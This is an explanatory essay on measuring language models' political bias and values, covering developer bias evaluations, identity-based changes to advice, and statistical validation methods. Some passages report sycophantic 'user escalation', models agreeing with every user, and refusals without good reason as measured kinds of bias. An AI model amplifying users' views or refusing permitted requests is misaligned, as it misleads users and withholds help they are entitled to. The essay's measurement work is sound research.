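OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests whether a model takes on the slant of a political question. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. The neutral prompt on immigration is about how the border relates to security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative prompt begins, "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control."

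GPT-5 scored each reply from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias. One, *user escalation*, is repeating and amplifying the user's political stance. The others are dismissing the user's view, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI allows a model to mirror the user's tone but not to change its reasoning, coverage or facts.

The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Escalation was among the three most common kinds of bias. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and bias scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models than for its earlier ones. Charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. However, the five versions of a question are often about different things. The mildly conservative border question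 is only about the costs of an open border, so even a fair answer will contain more about costs. It is also unclear whether the liberal and conservative prompts were equally provocative, and any imbalance could affect the difference between their results.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses show signs of political bias. It acknowledges that the figure is low partly because users rarely ask slanted political questions. If one message in a thousand were slanted, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that a tenth of the replies to those messages were biased.

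Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses mirrored prompts instead. Each of its 1,350 pairs, which cover 150 topics, makes the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The test conditions weren't entirely equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual standing instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic has found that such instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness.

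When GPT-5 graded the same pairs, it agreed with Claude's verdict 92% of the time. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82%. The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

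The two tests detect different faults. A model that enthusiastically agrees with everyone could do very well on the mirrored prompts, because it would write an equally good essay for each side, but OpenAI's test would penalise it for escalation. A model that always argues for one party would fail the mirrored test even though it never adapts to the user. Anthropic's second measure, the share of replies that acknowledge opposing views, makes it somewhat harder for a model that agrees with everyone to score well. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

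Later models have done at least as well on Anthropic's tests. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on bias and integrity comparable to those of Opus 4.8, and adds a multi-turn test of election integrity. Multi-turn tests are also important for measuring agreement with the user, because a user may push back on a balanced first answer, and the 2025 test of mirrored prompts stopped after one reply.

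### Changing advice because of a guessed identity

Kearney and colleagues cite studies in which simple classifiers could predict a user's age or gender from a model's internal activity. This information could affect the model's replies, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

Evidence on the replies themselves is mixed. Kearney and colleagues cite research in which models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in AAE. They also cite a study that found no significant difference between AAE and Standard English in which places to live and universities were recommended. Their own results show differences between groups, but style, opinions and stated identity vary together in the PRISM conversations.

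Researchers could separate these by changing one at a time in the theatre request:

- write it in AAE,
- write it in Standard English and add that family should always come first,
- write it in Standard English and state the user's age, ethnicity or income.

If a stated identity changes the advice in the same way as the dialect does, the model may well be inferring that identity from the dialect. If only the dialect changes the advice, another explanation is more likely, such as a tendency to answer casual requests less thoroughly.

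### When adapting to the user is good service

A doctor would treat a two-week fever differently in an 80-year-old than in a 20-year-old, and a good assistant should too if it knows the patient's age. To avoid this complication, Kearney and colleagues had a doctor check that the right advice for each symptom did not depend on the user's characteristics, so an age-related difference in those answers is a fault.

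The same reasoning applies to values. Someone who says that her faith matters to her and asks for help planning a funeral will probably want suggestions that respect it. If the model instead guesses her faith from her spelling, it replaces her values with a stereotype. The model would also be wrong to tell a religious user that a disputed historical claim is settled because she seems to want it to be. In many cases, it helps to imagine showing two users each other's replies. They might be happy with different funeral readings, but neither would accept being given different rules on who qualifies for a benefit.

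Matching someone's style is also welcome only up to a point. A short, informal answer to a short, informal question is usually helpful. Replying in a user's dialect may seem friendly or mocking, and Kou and colleagues think that is for the dialect's speakers to decide. When the researchers simply rewarded dialect in training, one version of a model used up to 9.47 times as many Singlish features as the user had, and the model began to use dialect with people who wrote in Standard English. They then rewarded replies that matched the user's level of dialect, which increased matching without a detectable rise in dialect for Standard English users.

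### Surveys that use a single voice

A questionnaire written in one neutral voice is like the survey in which one interviewer questions all 1,000 people. Suppose model A scores 4 on respect for tradition with every user, while model B scores 5 with users who write formally, 3 with users who write casually, and 4 on the questionnaire. Both models get the same result on the questionnaire, and neither repeating it nor adding items in the same voice would reveal the difference. Nguyen and Ahmad used friendly and combative prompts to vary the tone of the standing instructions, but they kept the survey questions in the same style.

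Questionnaires use carefully edited standard language, so their neutral voice is also the voice of a particular kind of user. A score of 4 describes how the model answers someone who writes like that. None of the studies described here shows whether the model would express the same values to a teenager who types without punctuation, or to someone who opens with a political complaint. Kearney and colleagues collected only one-word answers and dollar figures, Kou and colleagues analysed only the form of the replies, and the developers' tests cover only politics.

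## How to validate a measure of a model's values

A measure of a model's values can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing, or it can work in English but fail in Hindi. No single test catches every fault, so researchers can run six checks, from easiest to hardest, and narrow or drop the claim when one fails. Suppose a researcher wants to claim that model A puts more weight on caution than model B.

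### Stating what the claim covers

Researchers use the word "caution" for different things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about how AI assistants behave, gave them to 25 models and used factor analysis to find five traits. The trait closest to caution is guardedness, which is mostly about refusing ambiguous requests. Unrequested disclaimers count toward a separate trait, verbosity. On Anthropic's deference–caution axis, caution is mainly responsible guidance and harm reduction. If a user asks how to combine two painkillers, a model that explains the safe doses and adds a warning is cautious by Anthropic's definition but not very guarded by Contreras's.

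A claim that one model gives a value "more weight" should also say what that value is weighed against, such as giving users what they asked for. *STONIC* (2026), a proposal for measuring language models' values, treats the answer format and the scorer as part of what a study measures, so the claim should mention those too. The full claim might be: "When people ask in English, Arabic or Hindi for advice on decisions that could hurt them, A puts avoiding harm ahead of fulfilling the request more often than B, as judged by readers who don't know which model replied." The researcher also records each model's version, standing instructions and temperature, and sends both models the same requests so that a difference between their users isn't mistaken for a difference between the models.

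Researchers also need a rule for handling refusals. As Nguyen and Ahmad point out, refusals aren't random gaps in the data. A refusal may even be the clearest evidence of caution, so dropping refusals would remove the most cautious replies of the most cautious model.

Writing down which result would count against the claim takes little time. If the researcher can't name one, the later steps can't test the claim. Contreras registered a plan before collecting any data and listed every departure from it, which makes it harder to redefine a trait after seeing the results.

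### Sampling wordings and items

Cronbach and colleagues set out *generalizability theory* in 1972 to separate the sources of error in a test score. To use it here, the researcher needs a panel of models, not just A and B. Each model answers every item in every wording, which makes the design *fully crossed*. An item might be the question about painkillers, and a wording is one way of phrasing it. Readers score the caution of each reply from 1 to 7, and the researcher splits the variance of the scores into parts:

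- models: lasting differences in average caution,
- model by wording: a phrasing makes some models more cautious than others,
- model by item: a topic does the same,
- residual: chance and everything else.

A wording that makes every model equally more cautious doesn't matter, because it leaves the differences between models unchanged. With *w* wordings and *i* items, the generalizability coefficient is

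coefficient = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model by wording)/*w* + σ²(model by item)/*i* + σ²(residual)/(*wi*))

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between them. Researchers often aim for at least 0.8. Suppose the four variances are 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.30. With one wording and one item, the coefficient is 0.20/1.00 = 0.20. With ten wordings and ten items, it is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.003) = 0.79.

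| Wordings | Items | Replies per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.79 |

The last three rows require the same number of replies. With a single wording, adding items can't raise the coefficient above 0.20/(0.20 + 0.30) = 0.40, no matter how many are added, because every item shares the same quirk of phrasing.

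A coefficient of 0.79 may still be too low to separate two particular models. The smallest difference a researcher can reliably detect is about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), where the error variance is the sum of the last three terms in the denominator. With ten wordings and ten items, that is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.053) = 0.64 points. If the models' true scores follow a normal distribution, only about 31% of pairs differ by that much. Using twenty of each would lower the threshold to 0.44 but require four times as many responses. If A and B differ by less than 0.44, even the larger set of responses can't show which is more cautious.

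The same limit applies to whoever scores the replies. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 scores that language models gave to other models' replies. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chat models, the coefficient with one judge could not exceed 0.60, however many questions there were. Leaving out three of the nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, raised that limit to 0.80. These judges scored quality rather than values, so the limits for caution may differ, but relying on a single labeller is risky for the same reason.

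Comparing replies may work better than scoring them one at a time. In a test with eleven systems, the limit for one judge rose to 0.986 when judges chose between two replies. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. To check the claim about caution, readers could see A's and B's replies to the same request side by side, in both orders, and pick the more cautious one.

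The coefficient also depends on which models are in the panel, a problem it shares with Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between models fell to 1.9–4.2% of the variance on three of four question sets. The smallest detectable difference avoids this problem because its formula doesn't include the variance between models.

A small pilot shows where extra replies are worth paying for. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used this approach to plan a test with 141 replies to safety prompts. Moving from one wording and one judge to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The best design varies with the task.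 On a multiple-choice knowledge test, most of the variance came from the questions and very little from the wording.

Messing also requires all wordings to share the same task, answer format and reasoning mode. Asking a model to reason step by step may change what the question measures, so it belongs in a separate comparison. Researchers who repeat prompts should check that each reply is new. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeated requests initially returned an identical stored response, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

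### What averaging can hide

Averaging over wordings makes sense because the claim isn't about any one phrasing, but an average over languages doesn't describe the replies that people who write in Hindi get. Suppose model A scores 0.8 points higher than model B on caution in English, 0.2 higher in Arabic and 0.4 lower in Hindi, which averages to 0.2 higher. Adding more languages with a similar spread would make that average more precise, but A would still be less cautious than B in Hindi.

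In generalizability theory, the researcher has to choose whether to treat this variation as error or as a result. Messing treats wordings and items as samples from a larger set, so averaging over them reduces their effects. For settings that researchers choose deliberately, such as the temperature or scoring method, Messing recommends showing how the result changes across settings. If a claim covers more than one language or type of user, the researcher also needs to show how the result changes across those. Comparing languages also requires correcting for the labeller's errors and testing for measurement invariance. Matched pairs of requests can isolate the effect of a user's style.

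If the difference changes direction between languages, the researcher can still report that A is more cautious in English. Each extra language requires another full set of replies and readers who know that language.

### Measuring caution in three ways

A precise score may still reflect a habit tied to one method, such as picking high numbers on questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* in 1959 to detect this. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all the scores. To validate a measure of caution, for example, a researcher could measure both caution and warmth through a questionnaire, choices in scenarios and labelled conversations. The table shows invented correlations across a panel of models.

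| Correlation between | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Caution in the questionnaire and caution in scenarios | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Caution in the questionnaire and caution in conversations | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Caution in scenarios and caution in conversations | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Caution and warmth, both in the questionnaire | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Caution and warmth, both in scenarios | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Caution and warmth, both in conversations | 0.25 | 0.60 |
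| Caution by one method and warmth by another | 0.10–0.20 | 0.10–0.20 |

To pass, the correlations in the first three rows must be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between caution and warmth, whether or not the two traits are measured by the same method. In the failing column, caution scores from the questionnaire correlate more strongly with warmth scores from the questionnaire than with caution scores from any other method.

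*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) ran this test on models playing 75 personas. Scores for the same trait by different methods correlated at 0.73 on average, and 68% of the tests met all three conditions. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest traits to tell apart from others. These results are fairly good, but they concern how consistently models play a role.

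When two methods measure the same set of traits, low correlations between different traits are reassuring only if the methods agree about each trait. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), two ways of deriving psychological profiles from text gave scores for the same trait that correlated at only 0.06 on average, and correlations between different traits were similarly low. The paper interprets the low correlations between different traits as a sign that neither method confuses distinct traits, but unrelated scores would produce the same pattern.

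Contreras's results for caution resemble the failing column. The questionnaire was very reliable, with an internal consistency of 0.94 for guardedness, but models' scores correlated at −0.14 with human ratings of how guarded their replies were. Noise in the human ratings explains little of this. Their reliability of 0.62 would have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.78, and they correlated at 0.63 with ratings by a panel of language models. Scores from the questionnaire's direct statements and from its scenarios were also unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07 across its dimensions.

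Contreras's results may not show that models can't accurately describe their own caution, because only four of the twenty test prompts were meant to draw out guardedness, and a request that carries no risk is a poor test of caution. On those four prompts, the correlation with human ratings was 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62, which is too uncertain to count as a success.

A questionnaire can also agree with human raters by chance when only two models are compared. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.66 standard deviations above Claude Opus 4.6 on a questionnaire for guardedness, and human raters put it 1.65 above. A researcher who tested only those two models would have concluded that the questionnaire worked, although it failed across all 25 models.

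Methods used to check each other need to have different weaknesses. On responsiveness, a trait close to being a good assistant, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. If the same model writes the scenarios and labels the conversations, the two measures may agree because both reflect that model's idea of caution.

It also helps to try the scenarios on people first. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 65 Vietnamese participants ten survey questions and thirty matching scenarios. Their direct answers predicted their choices on six of the ten topics. Some scenarios didn't match their questions closely. The happiness scenarios, for instance, set happiness against duty, which the survey question doesn't mention. The correlation between a model's survey answers and its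 choices needn't be close to 1, since people's questionnaire answers correlated only modestly with their choices in Huang and colleagues' dilemmas.

When the methods disagree, the researcher has to make a narrower claim, such as "A describes itself as more cautious than B." Human ratings are fairly cheap. Contreras paid 151 raters $2.50 each, about $380 in all, for 906 ratings of 300 replies. Adding models is harder, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about fifty models.

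### Training a model to be cautious

A *known-groups test* applies a measure to groups that researchers already know to differ. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used one to check a questionnaire on which people judge an AI system's values. Some participants rated a car that made a careful left turn, and others rated one that made a risky left turn. The average scores on the part about values shown in behaviour differed by 0.81 standard deviations, a large effect. The test needed 495 extra participants at £0.75 each, or about £370 in total.

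With language models, researchers can create the groups themselves. They can train one copy of a model to be more cautious, leave another unchanged, and check whether the measure detects the difference. Arora, Schluter and colleagues came close to this in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (May 2026), although they were studying the side effects of such training. They trained eight open-weight models towards each of fifteen values separately, using pairs of replies in which only one expressed the value. In other versions, they instructed the model to express the value, or combined the instruction with training.

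They then had each model answer 6,360 prompts about political issues and counted how often a labeller found the value in the answers. The table averages the results over the fifteen values. "Base" models have had no instruction tuning.

| Model | Unchanged | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-Base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| OLMo-2-Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
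| Mistral-Base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |

The labeller clearly responded to instructions, but training alone raised the rate by less than two percentage points in the Instruct models. Either weak training or an insensitive labeller could explain the small increase. Human readers who don't know which copy was trained could help distinguish between the two. If they find more caution in the trained copy and the measure doesn't detect it, the measure has failed. If they see no difference either, the training didn't work and the result doesn't test the measure.

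The study is also circular because Arora and colleagues used the same labelling method to choose the training replies and to score the results. A known-groups test must avoid this. If the method mislabels enthusiasm as empathy, it will select enthusiastic replies for training, the model will become more enthusiastic, and its empathy score will rise.

Human annotators agreed with the labeller less often about empathy than about any other value, which gives some reason for concern. When Arora and colleagues showed people replies that the labeller had marked as empathetic, at least one of three annotators agreed for only 38% of them. The average over the fifteen values was 77%, and agreement was nearly complete for violence and deception. Yet after training and instruction, the labeller found empathy in about 71% of replies, more than any other value. Arora and colleagues suggest that annotators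 overlook empathy because they expect it from every assistant. That may be right, but the labeller and human readers would still be using the word differently.

A good test also needs a copy of the model trained towards a different value, because training on one value affects others. Models trained and instructed to show creativity also showed innovation, and those trained for justice also showed fairness. Training for honesty, empathy or legality made models refuse harmful requests more often. A measure of caution that counts refusals would therefore rise in a model trained for honesty. To pass the test, it should rise more in the copy trained for caution than in the copy trained for honesty.

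Caution wasn't among the fifteen values, so researchers would have to run this test themselves. People should choose the training replies, and training at several strengths would show whether the measure detects small differences as well as large ones. Arora and colleagues used models with 8 to 13 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added parameters, which keeps costs down. If A and B are closed models, a measure that passes this test on a small open model may still not work on them.

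### Predicting new behaviour

The measure should next predict behaviour that the researcher didn't use to develop it. The new behaviour also has to differ in kind from the original questions. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities, for example, predicted further choices of the same kind very well but had no detectable effect on the models' writing.

For the claim about caution, the researcher could collect 200 new risky requests and register a prediction of how often each model will put avoiding harm first. The baseline is the average behaviour of other models, which requires no information about A or B. One way to compare the two is

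improvement = 1 − (squared error of the measure / squared error of the baseline)

Suppose other models put avoiding harm first in 40% of cases, so the baseline predicts 40% for both A and B. The measure predicts 55% for A and 35% for B, and the actual rates are 50% and 38%. The baseline's squared errors add up to 10² + 2² = 104, and the measure's to 5² + 3² = 34. The improvement is 1 − 34/104 = 0.67. An improvement of zero or less would mean that the measure predicts no better than the baseline. A real test would use many models, because a measure can easily predict two models well by chance.

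The behavioural measure used to check a questionnaire needs to be validated too. Contreras counted phrases typical of refusals in models' replies, but rejected the count as a measure of caution because human raters found replies from models with higher counts less guarded (a correlation of −0.42). The count's correlation of 0.39 with self-reported guardedness is therefore not good evidence for the questionnaire. Reply length is more straightforward to measure, and models' descriptions of their own verbosity correlated with it at only 0.12.

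In work on models' accounts of themselves, Blandfort and Pawar have already tested registered predictions against other models' behaviour. The main expense is collecting and scoring new replies. A measure that fails this test may still describe how models answer a questionnaire, but a company shouldn't use it to choose a cautious assistant.

### Having outsiders repeat the labelling

In the last step, people with no stake in the result relabel the replies using their own instructions and, ideally, a different labeller. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) shows how to analyse such a comparison. Models from seven providers scored the same texts, and the paper separated real variation between texts from a provider's model scoring everything higher and from models disagreeing about particular texts.

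A labeller that overestimates caution does little harm to a comparison between two models if it labels both models' conversations. But if each developer labels its own model's conversations, differences between the labellers will show up as differences between the models.

Agreement between several AI labellers is weak evidence that they are right. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were closer to each other than to expert ratings. Combining models made the ratings match pupils' learning less well, and the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Switching labellers would therefore have removed little of the error, so outsiders need some labels from people.

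Access to real conversations is the main obstacle. *Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, August 2026) described a pilot in which three outside groups studied how people use Claude: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

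The researchers wrote questions such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" and Claude answered them for each conversation. The researchers never saw the conversations, only totals and descriptions of groups of similar answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company could review the work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and ways around its usage policies, and the researchers could publish unflattering findings. Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of answers in each study, plus all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because its wording had probably produced misleading descriptions. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed.

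This let outsiders control the questions, but Claude still read and labelled every conversation, and nobody could check its answers against the text. The groups had tried out their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also cautions that its original paper on the labelling tool didn't validate the tool's judgments of how a model behaves. If a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where there is none, so a question about caution would need a "nothing notable" option.

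None of the three groups in Anthropic's pilot set out to measure Claude's values. Oxford came closest. Its early results suggest that users pushed back more when Claude refused or disagreed. METR's sample spanned the release of a new Claude model, so its design could be used to compare how cautious two Claude models are. Comparing Claude with another company's model would require similar access from that company. The pilot left out business and API customers, and Anthropic found it slow and resource-intensive to run. It began in February, and two of the three groups hadn't finished their write-ups when Anthropic announced it.

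Outsiders can do part of this without a company's help. They can send the same public requests to models A and B, have people label a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and publish everything for others to relabel. If their result contradicts the developer's, the claim may depend on the labeller or on how the public requests differ from real traffic. To find out which, an independent reviewer would have to read a sample of real conversations, perhaps ones users agreed to share.
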